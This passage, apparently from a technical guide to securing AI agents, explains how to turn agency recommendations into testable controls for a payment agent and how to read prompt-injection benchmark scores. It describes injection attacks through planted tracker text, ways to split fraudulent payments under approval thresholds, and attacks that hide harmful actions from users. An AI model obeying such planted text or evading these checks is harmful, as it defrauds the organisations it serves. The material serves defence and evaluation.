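Some recommendations don't suit a check during operation. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves runtime guardrails, which intervene while the agent is working, for controls that are observable, determinate and time-sensitive. The payment rule qualifies because software can check the amount and the approval, the rule is either met or not, and the money may be hard to recover once sent. A duty to treat suppliers fairly is less determinate, so it is better suited to human review or a periodic audit.

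Once the team has settled on an enforcement point, it can choose a mechanism. The finance system could hold each payment until it receives an approval record that names the recipient and amount, works only once and expires after an hour. Each detail prevents a specific failure. For example, an attacker could raise the payment after approval if the record didn't name the amount, and an automatic retry could pay the same invoice again if the record worked twice.

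Cuneo and colleagues also ask teams to record each control's owner, its dependencies and how it behaves when it fails. If the approval service goes down, payments should wait, even though some suppliers will be paid late.

### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence a team can collect depends on the claim. The sorting below is this reference's own, and the examples paraphrase the agencies' recommendations.

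| Evidence | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A conformance test settles it | The control has a specified behaviour that a pass-or-fail test can check | Deny access to any agent or key missing from the trusted registry |
| Only a measured rate is possible | The outcome depends on a model's or a person's judgement, which varies from case to case | Use filters to detect malicious instructions |
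| Only organisational records exist | The recommendation concerns duties and decisions | Define legal accountability and risk ownership |
| No accepted test exists | There is no agreed way to observe the property itself | Use interpretability tools to show the reasoning behind an agent's decisions |

A conformance test shows only whether a control follows its specification. For example, the registry control would pass even if someone had registered an agent that should not have access.

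The evidence a team needs often depends on how it implements a recommendation, as well as on the recommendation itself. A rule enforced outside the model is easier to test and harder to evade than one in the model's instructions. For example, the agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools. If the list is in the model's instructions, the team can only measure how often the model keeps to it. If the agent's software rejects every tool that isn't on the list, a conformance test is enough.

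Ordinary software can't enforce some rules. For example, an agent that negotiates with suppliers has to read their emails, and ordinary software can't reliably tell which sentences are attempts to instruct the agent. The team then has to accept a measured failure rate and limit the damage with other controls. If there is no accepted test, the team should say so in the evidence column. A demonstration on three hand-picked examples may help engineers, but it would mislead an auditor about how well the control has been tested.

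### Pass marks, residual risk and retests

A team should set the pass mark before running the test, because once it has seen the result it will be tempted to call it acceptable. For a conformance test, the pass mark is normally zero failures. For a measured rate, someone has to decide what failure rate the organisation can tolerate, and the agencies' guidance gives no figure. *SoK* (2026), a study of the attack surface of agents, recommends setting a target for each attack route during threat modelling and keeping sensitive actions under human approval until the results meet the targets.

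The tolerable attack success rate depends partly on how often an attacker can try. If 2 per cent of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That may be acceptable if a later control catches the result, but not if a successful attack sends money straight to the attacker.

The pass mark also needs a minimum for utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that refused every purchase would also resist every attack. The scorer should be specified too, because scorers can disagree. When Ghosh and colleagues used two models to judge whether attacks had compromised their agent, one model counted 24 per cent of attacks as successful and the other 21 per cent. For payments, checking the finance system's ledger is better than relying on a model's judgement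 or the agent's own account.

A control that passes its test leaves residual risk, and someone should be responsible for it. With a $5,000 threshold, an attacker could split a $20,000 theft into five payments of $4,000. A daily limit for each supplier would reduce this risk, but an attacker could still use several suppliers. A buyer might also approve a convincing false invoice.

Cuneo and colleagues label each candidate control as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last label is useful for products that a company has bought but not tested with the agent in question, which otherwise tend to appear in compliance tables as working controls.

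Results also go out of date. *SoK* recommends treating changes to prompts and policies as production changes, with a risk assessment and a check for worse security results. For the procurement agent, the team should retest after any of these changes:

- a new model version or edited instructions
- a new or updated tool
- a higher approval threshold or wider account permissions
- another agent starting to rely on its output

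Without later reviews, the organisation in the agencies' scenario had no occasion to notice when other agents began to trust this one.

### Four recommendations for the procurement agent

The table applies the procedure to four of the agencies' recommendations. An instruction hierarchy sets which sources of text take priority for the model. Just-in-time credentials last only as long as an action needs them. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the task that people approved. All the figures are illustrative.

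| Recommendation | Claim | Enforcement point and mechanism | Evidence and pass mark | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a clear instruction hierarchy | Text from the tracker doesn't make the agent request a payment that no buyer asked for | Inside the model, which receives tool output marked as lower priority | Measured rate: at most 2% of 500 attacks tuned to this defence produce a request, and the agent completes at least 95% of ordinary purchases | Some attacks succeed |
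| Require just-in-time credentials for privileged actions | The finance system accepts no payment call without a valid credential for that payment | The finance system checks a credential that lasts five minutes and covers one approved payment | Conformance test: it refuses all 40 calls with missing, expired, reused or mismatched credentials | An attacker may steal a credential and use it first |
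| Require human approval before high-impact actions | No payment above $5,000, bank-detail change or contract amendment takes effect without approval of its exact contents | The finance and contract systems hold the action until they receive a matching approval record | Conformance test: none of 60 attempts to skip, alter or reuse an approval succeeds. Records show who set the threshold | Buyers approve false invoices, and smaller payments need no approval |
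| Monitor for goal drift | No payment call goes ahead if its supplier, item or price conflicts with the approved purchase request | The agent's software compares each call with the request before forwarding it | Conformance test: it blocks all 50 mismatched calls. No accepted test exists for what the model is really pursuing | A harmful call can match every field |

Suppose a false tracking update contains an instruction for the agent to pay a new supplier $20,000. If the instruction hierarchy fails and the agent requests the payment, the drift check in the agent's software should block the call because it matches no purchase request. If that check also fails, the finance system should hold the payment because it has not been approved. If the attacker instead calls the finance system directly from the tracker, the call bypasses the model and the agent's software, so the hierarchy and drift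 check have no effect and only the credential and approval checks remain.

The credential control shows how a team can follow a recommendation and gain little from it. If the agent can obtain a payment credential whenever it asks, a hijacked agent will ask for one and can make a fraudulent payment before the credential expires five minutes later. The company can prevent this for large payments by issuing the credential only after a buyer approves the payment. It then has to test the two controls together, because each could pass a separate test while the link between them is broken. Smaller payments need another condition, such as a match with a purchase request that a buyer has already approved.

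The same attack run can produce two useful results. Suppose the agent requests a payment in nine of the 500 attacks and the finance system makes none of those payments. The model's failure rate is 1.8 per cent, while the rate of unauthorised payments is zero. If the company reports only the second rate, people won't be able to tell from it how heavily the company relies on the later checks. If someone then raises the approval threshold to save time, some of those nine payments could go through.

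For goal drift, the agencies recommend "comparing active objectives against approved baseline specifications before execution". Software can do this when the objective and the baseline are both structured records. If a buyer approved 20 laptops from one supplier, a call that pays a different supplier fails the comparison. But nobody can read the model's objective as reliably as a purchase request, and an agent could state the approved objective while acting on another. The baseline also needs protection, since an attacker who can edit the purchase request can make a fraudulent payment match it. The agencies' advice to apply cryptographic integrity checks to task definitions would help detect such edits.

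Even if all four controls pass, the company should record, with the residual risks, that a payment agent departs from the agencies' low-risk-only advice.

### Signs of a weak translation

Some control descriptions are too vague to test. "We monitor the agent" is hard to test because it doesn't identify an event, a threshold or a person who responds. The agencies' own wording is sometimes vague too, as when they recommend monitoring "all agent operations, including internal processes". A quick check is to try writing a test that the control could fail. "The system alerts the duty buyer within one minute when the agent requests a change to bank details" can fail in several ways.

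A more dangerous mistake is to present a control inside the model as a hard limit. Typically, a policy states that the agent "cannot" do something, but the only implementation is a sentence in its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues tested such a sentence by telling their research agent not to include links or text unrelated to its report's topic, then repeating attacks that tried to insert them. The average risk score fell by about half, but in every scenario at least one attack still received the maximum score. The instruction was worth adding, but an organisation could not have relied on it to prevent every data leak.

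Vendor tables can also mislead by listing one product against nearly every risk. The security company Lakera maps its products to OWASP's lists in *Security Framework Coverage*. One feature, "Dangerous Deviation detection", appears against five of the ten agentic risks, including goal hijacking and cascading failures. The feature may help with all five, but a single fault in it would weaken the defence against all of them.

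Lakera also has a column that lists, for every risk, the controls that remain the customer's responsibility. For insecure communication between agents, it lists cryptographic and identity controls. A problem arises when a customer copies the product columns into a compliance document but leaves out the customer column. A reviewer can check for this by crossing out the product and counting the risks that no longer have any control.

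Finally, teams sometimes present a test of the model as a test of the deployed system. They report the model and benchmark but not the tools, permissions or enforcement points. As Cuneo and colleagues point out, the same model can support a read-only assistant or an agent that changes company records, so its test results alone can't justify either deployment.

Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues show that the rest of the system affects risk, even when every stage uses the same model. Their research agent summarises its sources, refines the summary and writes a final report. When they planted attacks in retrieved documents, the mean risk score was 0.38 after the first summary but only 0.17 in the final report. When the user made the harmful request, the score rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. A test of the first stage alone would have overstated the risk from documents and slightly understated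 the risk from users.

### Whether published frameworks tested their controls

*AGENTSAFE*, AAGATE and the framework by Ghosh and colleagues already translate risks or standards into controls in some technical detail, but some were tested far more than others.

*AGENTSAFE*, by three IBM employees, starts from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. It lists everything an agent can do, links each capability to a risk and turns these links into access rules, approval steps and audit records. Its hospital example includes an unusually precise pass mark, under which the system might have to stop unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

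The validation plan proposes 50 to 100 test scenarios and names measures such as the share of prompt injections blocked, but it reports no results. Running each scenario once would give far too few trials to confirm 99.9 per cent reliability. The plan also combines its measures into a single Risk Coverage Score, so good results on privacy could hide a failure to stop a payment. Teams would do better to keep a separate pass mark for each claim.

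*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) turns NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into a software architecture. Its most useful feature for the procurement agent is a single gateway for external actions. An agent puts its request in a queue, and the gateway checks it against lists of permitted actions and rate limits, carries it out if the rules allow, and logs the request and response. The network blocks other outbound traffic, so a compromised tool should not be able to bypass the gateway. The gateway is a clear enforcement point, and a team could write conformance tests for it fairly easily.

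Huang and colleagues provide open-source software and screenshots but don't report testing the gateway against attacks. Their crosswalk to the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and an ISO standard has an "Evidence" column, whose entries mostly refer to sections of their own paper. Those sections describe the intended controls but give no evidence that they work. AAGATE also uses a language model to translate regulations into machine-readable rules. Someone should compare those rules with the original text, because software that correctly enforces a mistranslated rule could still pass every later conformance test.

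Ghosh and colleagues, at Nvidia and Lakera, ran attacks on a working research assistant. They tested 22 threat snapshots with 21 attacks each and repeated every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They inserted the hostile text directly into search results, which assumes that the attacker has already got a document retrieved. This makes weak components easier to find, but it doesn't measure how likely an outsider's attack is to succeed from start to finish.

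In a separate experiment, they made 2,200 harmful requests as users of the assistant. Adding safety rules to the prompts and a small model that screens content cut the requests' success rate from 24.0 to 3.7 per cent. The requests sought harmful content such as hate speech or advice on weapons, so this improvement is weak evidence that the same defences would stop a compromised tool from moving money.

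Their measurements have other limits. A language model scored many of the attacks in the main study, and its score exactly matched a human's in 76.8 per cent of a sample of 99 outputs. That study didn't measure utility, so any loss of utility from its added instructions is unknown. More than 10,000 records of its runs are public, but one of the tools used to generate attacks is proprietary, which makes the study harder to repeat in full.

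They also tested only prompt rules and the screening model, although their framework recommends other defences, including least privilege, sandboxing and human approval for irreversible steps. The assistant's tools could only search and read, so the study couldn't test the misuse of tools that change something. So none of the three papers reports test results for the controls that matter most to the procurement agent. A company building one could borrow AAGATE's gateway, *AGENTSAFE*'s register of capabilities and the threat snapshots, but it would have to produce its own evidence on payments.

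## Choosing a benchmark and reading its score

The company with the procurement agent has to test its payment controls itself, but published benchmarks can help it assess the model's behaviour, such as how often planted text makes an agent request a payment. The company needs a benchmark whose attacker resembles the attackers it faces. It also has to read the score with some caution, because many published scores overstate the actual protection.

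### How AgentDojo is built

AgentDojo is a good benchmark to examine because its scoring is simple and researchers still test defences on it two years after its release. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent tools to read and change invented emails, bookings and bank records in four simulated environments. Each environment has user tasks, which are honest requests such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals. The test cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

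| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |
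| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

In each test case, the benchmark's software writes the attacker's text into a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a web page. Every user task also comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues used these sequences to put the attacker's text where the agent must read it to complete the task, because an agent that never read the text could still earn a good security score.

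Ordinary code compares the environment before and after the agent's run. For example, if the attacker wanted money, the code checks whether money moved. Some other benchmarks use a language model to judge the result, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Researchers can also run each injection task alone, as if the user had asked for it, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent can't complete the task even then, a failed attack is weak evidence of security. The same paper counts more than 900 task combinations in AgentDojo, up from 629 in 2024, so AgentDojo scores are comparable only if they're from the same version.

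### Utility and attack success

AgentDojo produces three scores:

- **Benign utility** = user tasks the agent solves with no attack under way ÷ all user tasks
- **Utility under attack** = test cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing for the attacker ÷ all test cases
- **Attack success rate** = test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all test cases

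Suppose an agent solves 80 of the 97 user tasks when nobody attacks it, a benign utility of 82 per cent. Under attack, it solves the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal in 440 of the 629 cases (70 per cent), and it carries out the attacker's goal in 63 (10 per cent). In the other 126 cases it does neither, perhaps because it noticed the planted text and stopped. Reporting only the attack success rate would leave out those 126 failures, which matter to a company whose suppliers are waiting for payment.

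The drop from 82 to 70 per cent isn't purely the effect of the attacks, because the two scores weight the environments differently. Banking supplies 16 of the 97 user tasks but 144 of the 629 test cases, so its share rises from 16 to 23 per cent. An agent that is bad at banking would have a lower utility score under attack even if it ignored every planted instruction. Comparing results within one environment avoids the problem.

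The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Without an attack, no model solved more than 66 per cent of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25 per cent of cases. But two findings still help in interpreting newer scores. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too, so a low attack success rate can reflect a lack of capability. Success rates also varied widely around the average. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while attacks never achieved one two-part goal in the travel environment.

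Small changes to the attack also changed the score. When the planted message addressed the user or the model by the wrong name, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from about 46 to 23 per cent. A benchmark that uses only one wording can therefore make an agent look twice as safe as it would with another wording.

### Benchmarks for other threats

AgentDojo tests tool-calling agents against indirect injection, in which an outsider plants text for the agent to read. Agent Security Bench (2025) also covers tool-calling agents, and compares attacks and defences across a wider range of scenarios. WASP (2025) tests indirect injection against agents that operate a computer.

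AgentHarm measures whether an agent refuses openly malicious tasks. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses it to test a safety filter, describes these as multi-step tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Under indirect injection, by contrast, the agent should finish the user's task and ignore the planted text. A high refusal rate on AgentHarm would therefore be some evidence that the procurement company's agent would refuse a dishonest buyer's requests, but not that it would ignore instructions planted in a compromised delivery tracker.

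*StepGuard* also uses AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with longer, more open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Some of the third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, and the agent needs them to finish, so a defence can't do well by making the agent ignore every outside instruction. Such a defence could do very well on a benchmark where all outside instructions are hostile, but it would be of little use to an agent that has to follow a supplier's ordering procedure.

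Among 2026 benchmarks, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena provides the strongest evidence about current models. It is a recurring public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the first large round, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. People attack the models live, and the organisers plan new scenarios and newer models for each round.

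| Benchmark | Attacker | What it measures | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Outsider who plants text | Attack success and utility in four simulated environments | Comparing defences for tool-calling agents |
| Agent Security Bench | Mainly an outsider | Attacks and defences across many tool-use scenarios | Wider comparisons of the same kind |
| WASP | Outsider who plants text | Resistance of agents that operate a computer | Browser and desktop agents |
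| AgentHarm | The user | Whether the agent refuses harmful tasks | Misuse by staff or customers |
| AgentDyn | Outsider who plants text | Security and utility when some outside instructions are legitimate | Checking that a defence leaves the agent useful |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Many people, with feedback | Harmful actions that the agent also hides from the user | Comparing current models |

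For the procurement agent, AgentDojo's Banking environment is the closest published match to the tracker attack. Its 144 cases include paying bills, but none involves a finance system that requires a matching approval.

### Repeated attempts

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

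Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark for three different numbers of attempts. The middle column below shows the results of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
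| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap probably arises because some targets fail quickly while others resist almost everything, so later attempts are mostly against targets that have already resisted earlier ones. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success, since an attacker who learns from each failure may improve. Rates measured at several numbers of attempts are therefore better evidence than a calculation from one rate. If a developer publishes only the single-attempt rate, the formula at least shows how much higher the rate could be after repeated attempts.

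### Small samples

A test with no successful attacks doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If all 629 of AgentDojo's attacks failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This limit is the solution to (1 − *p*)⁶²⁹ = 0.05, where *p* is the rate at which all 629 attacks would fail 5 per cent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

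Even that limit is too low, because the 629 cases reuse the same 27 attacker goals. If the goal alone decided the outcome, there would be only 27 separate trials, and the upper limit would be about 10 per cent. The correct limit is presumably between the two.

The same reasoning applies to the procurement agent's pass mark, which allows at most 2 per cent of 500 attacks to produce a payment request. Nine successful attacks, or 1.8 per cent, would pass, but the true rate could still be about 3.1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2 per cent, the company could accept no more than four. This arithmetic matters much less for a conformance test of fixed software. A finance system that refuses one expired credential will normally refuse the next, so the testers should try other kinds of bad credential.

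### Layers of defence

Organisations often combine defences and multiply their failure rates. If a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and the model obeys 10 per cent, multiplying gives a combined rate of 1 per cent. This is correct only if the two fail independently. Out of 1,000 attacks, the filter misses 100, and with independent failures the model obeys 10 of those. But if the same harmless-looking attacks get past both, the model could obey all 100. The combined rate would then be 10 per cent, the same as with the filter alone.

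The general formula is P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed). A team can measure the last term by running the second layer only on attacks that got past the first. If 60 of the 100 attacks that got past the filter also succeeded against the model, the combined rate would be 6 per cent, six times the figure from simple multiplication.

Two layers of defence are more likely to fail together when both rely on a language model to interpret the same text. A filter and a buyer's approval of a payment are less likely to fail together, though a message persuasive enough to get past the filter might also persuade a tired buyer.

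### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Many published defences have faced only static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 12 published defences. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The defences use added instructions, extra training, filters or checks meant to be hidden from the attacker.

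Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method to suit each defence, gave the automated methods ample computing power, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against one specially trained model rose from 2 per cent with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. For two defences based on instructions, the rate rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent.

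On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. People may therefore still break a defence that survives an automated adaptive attack, even though that is a harder test than a static attack.

Scores on static benchmarks overstate protection partly because developers can see the attacks in advance. They may train a model on those attacks or adjust a filter until it catches them, without making the system any better at resisting new ones. Older attacks can also inflate the score, because a model may resist text written to fool its predecessors.

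Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure, so their rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They also assumed an attacker with large resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. All 12 defences depend on a model or classifier resisting or recognising hostile text, so the results give no reason to doubt a control that doesn't, such as a finance system that refuses every payment without an approval record.

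Fixed attacks remain useful as regression tests, which check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. They are easy to repeat, and a failure is informative, but people tend to read too much into a pass.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan ran an earlier competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules for every type of target behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct ones.

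The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks to make the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per target behaviour, attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the share was nearly 100 per cent for most models. The models tested were from early 2025, and later ones have done better on other Gray Swan tests.

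The round that Dziemian and colleagues describe focused on indirect injection. It had 464 participants and tested 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-calling agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, did not mention it in its final answer to the user. Code checked whether the agent had carried out the action in nearly every scenario, and a language model usually judged the answer.

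Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend heavily on whether the denominator is attempts or submissions, because participants could try an attack and look at the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The competition recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 per cent. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8 per cent.

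The concealment rule also lowers the headline score. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but roughly half of these didn't count because the answer failed the other criteria. For a company worried about payments, 16 per cent is the more relevant figure, because the money is lost whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

Another way to report the results is to count the scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which was 13 of 37 (35 per cent) for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer should want both figures, because the 0.5 per cent figure describes a typical attempt by a mixed group of participants, while the 35 per cent figure is closer to what a persistent group could achieve.

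Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because participants saw the preceding conversation and knew the exact action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and participants could not build up an attack over several turns. A skilled attacker with inside knowledge might do better than the average.

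Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test set of attacks collected against weak models can therefore make a strong model look invulnerable.

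Gray Swan publicly released 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Any of those closed models would score close to zero on this set because the organisers chose attacks that had failed on it. Gray Swan also gives each developer the attacks on its own models. This helps developers fix their models, but a later score on the same attacks may partly reflect training on them. New scenarios in each round reduce this problem.

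### What developers report in 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model that describes its tests and safeguards. In 2026 these cards rely less on fixed attack sets and more on automated attackers and Gray Swan's tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for a model from the company Reflection, includes the Arena and Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. It lists rounds of the Arena in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Anthropic introduced a benchmark for prompt injection for its Sonnet 5 model.

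OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, scoring so close to perfect that the tests no longer separated one model from another. OpenAI instead uses GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, and an external evaluation on the Arena. Astra resisted GPT-Red's indirect attacks 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor.

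The attack success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a large improvement. But over 100 independent attempts, a rate of 0.21 per cent would give about a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test attacker may resemble the one Astra learned to resist. Results against an attacker kept out of training, which OpenAI reports for half of its fixed jailbreak prompts, would be stronger evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

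Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 separates malicious use from prompt injection, and reports adaptive attacks on coding, computer use and browser use separately. Separate results are useful because attack success can vary widely between settings. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. With a graphical interface and extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

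Opus 5 did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on its browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test, its failure rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. "Solved" is too strong, because if each scenario counts as one trial, no failures in 129 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent. Anthropic's claim of near-immunity applies to its own software, so a customer who connects Opus 5 to different tools should test again.

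These results supersede the pessimistic numbers from 2025, at least for the best models. Adaptive testing is still justified, since it is probably how developers found many of the weaknesses they have since fixed. Developers' scores are still hard to compare because GPT-Red and Anthropic's internal attackers are different tests. The Arena offers a fairer comparison, provided both scores come from the same round and are for the same number of attempts.

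### Which attacks the benchmarks cover

Benchmark coverage is uneven. Dziemian and colleagues compare eight earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, WASP and AgentHarm. The totals below count the entries in their comparison.

| Feature | Benchmarks that have it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Agents that call tools | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 6 |
| Agents that operate a computer | 2 |
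| Coding agents | 0 |
| Attacks that must stay hidden from the user | 0 |
| Regular updates | 0 |

Dziemian and colleagues made the comparison to introduce a ninth benchmark that has all six features, so they had a reason to choose features that the others often lack. Researchers have also studied injection in coding tools outside these eight benchmarks. The overall pattern is still believable, because planted text that misdirects a tool-calling agent is the easiest attack to simulate, and several groups have simulated it.

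The comparison has no column for poisoned memory, MCP servers or messages between agents, which have separate benchmarks. It also omits stolen credentials and careless human approval. Most of the eight benchmarks concern goal hijacking and tool misuse, two of OWASP's ten agentic risks. A company that chose its controls based on which risks have scores would spend heavily on those two and could neglect identity risks and cascading failures.

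Even for indirect injection, the benchmarks leave out some situations. Debenedetti and colleagues note that AgentDojo doesn't cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context, where planted text could have no effect until a later task provides the right tool. In the Arena, the attacker controls one piece of content and the agent has one turn. Neither benchmark includes the opportunities an attacker would have against a procurement agent that works for weeks and reads hundreds of tracker updates.

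It is also unclear how far a ranking of models on one attack surface (a place where an attacker can reach the agent) holds on another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines this in 13 models from six providers, using AgentDojo. In the Arena round, most models were weakest in tool use, but Opus 4.5 was weaker in computer use, with a rate of 1.1 per cent there and 0.6 per cent in tool use.

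Such problems help explain why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" for now. The agencies describe sensitivity to wording, which AgentDojo's wrong-name result illustrates, and results that vary by scenario, as Opus 4.6's did across environments. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, in which case more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

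They advise building scenarios from the organisation's own threat model, then varying the tools, the model, the degree of autonomy, the presence of other agents and the timing. They also recommend sampling many responses to the same prompt, since an agent that behaves well once may not do so on a later run. For the procurement agent, testers could repeat the tracker attack with and without the other agents that rely on its output.

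Validating a whole agent can fairly be called "nearly impossible", because nobody can list every text it might read. Individual controls, such as the finance system's approval rule, are easier to validate because a conformance test can check them. The weaker the evidence about the model, the more of the protection should come from controls that a team can test this way.

### Questions to ask of a score

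The table applies nine questions to one published score, the 0.5 per cent attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena. A supplier should be able to answer the same questions about its own product.

| Question | Answer for the 0.5 per cent |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | An outsider who controls one piece of content that the agent reads |
| What counts as a success? | Usually a harmful action that the agent also hides from the user |
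| What is the denominator? | About 12,000 attempts, including those that participants never submitted |
| How does the result change with persistence? | At least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios |
| Could the attackers adapt? | Yes, they saw the responses and could revise their attacks |
| What happened to utility? | The rate doesn't cover it |
| Which version and settings? | Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off |
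| Who ran the test, and who paid? | Gray Swan, with sponsorship from government institutes and AI developers, including the model's own |
| Which of the buyer's controls did it include? | None of the buyer's own permissions, approval rules or payment limits |

A supplier that can't give the denominator or the number of attempts hasn't provided a usable score. If it can answer everything except the last question, the buyer has good evidence about a model but still needs to test the system around it.

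## Defending against instructions hidden in content

A model that usually ignores planted text makes the procurement agent safer, but the company still has to decide which defences to build around the model. Of the 128 papers Kim and colleagues reviewed, 60 present defences. They found that most work on agent security deals with particular routes of attack, mainly prompt injection.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make five relevant recommendations across the design, development and deployment stages. The agencies don't say which mechanisms to use, so the right-hand column lists the usual options.

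| Recommendation | Usual mechanism |
|---|---|
| Structure the context with a clear instruction hierarchy | Mark untrusted text, and use a model trained to rank instructions by source |
| Validate and sanitise all inputs | Reject or rewrite input that doesn't fit an expected format |
| Use prompt injection filters and semantic analysis | Run a classifier over inputs and tool results |
| Have a secondary agent validate new tasks against policy | Ask a second model to check each proposed action |
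| Define explicit control flows that bound the agent's planning | Fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted data |

The agencies write that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. The evidence supports that modest wording.

### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence is to show the model which text came from outside. The agent's software can wrap each email in tags, or repeat the user's task after the email so that a planted instruction isn't the last thing the model reads. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) describes more extensive marking, which either puts a special character between the words of the untrusted text or encodes the whole text so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. The model is told to treat anything in that form as data.

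Hines and colleagues at Microsoft reported that attack success fell from above 50 per cent to below 2 per cent, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Plain delimiters are much less effective. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo in 2024, roughly 40 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks also overcame the stronger versions.

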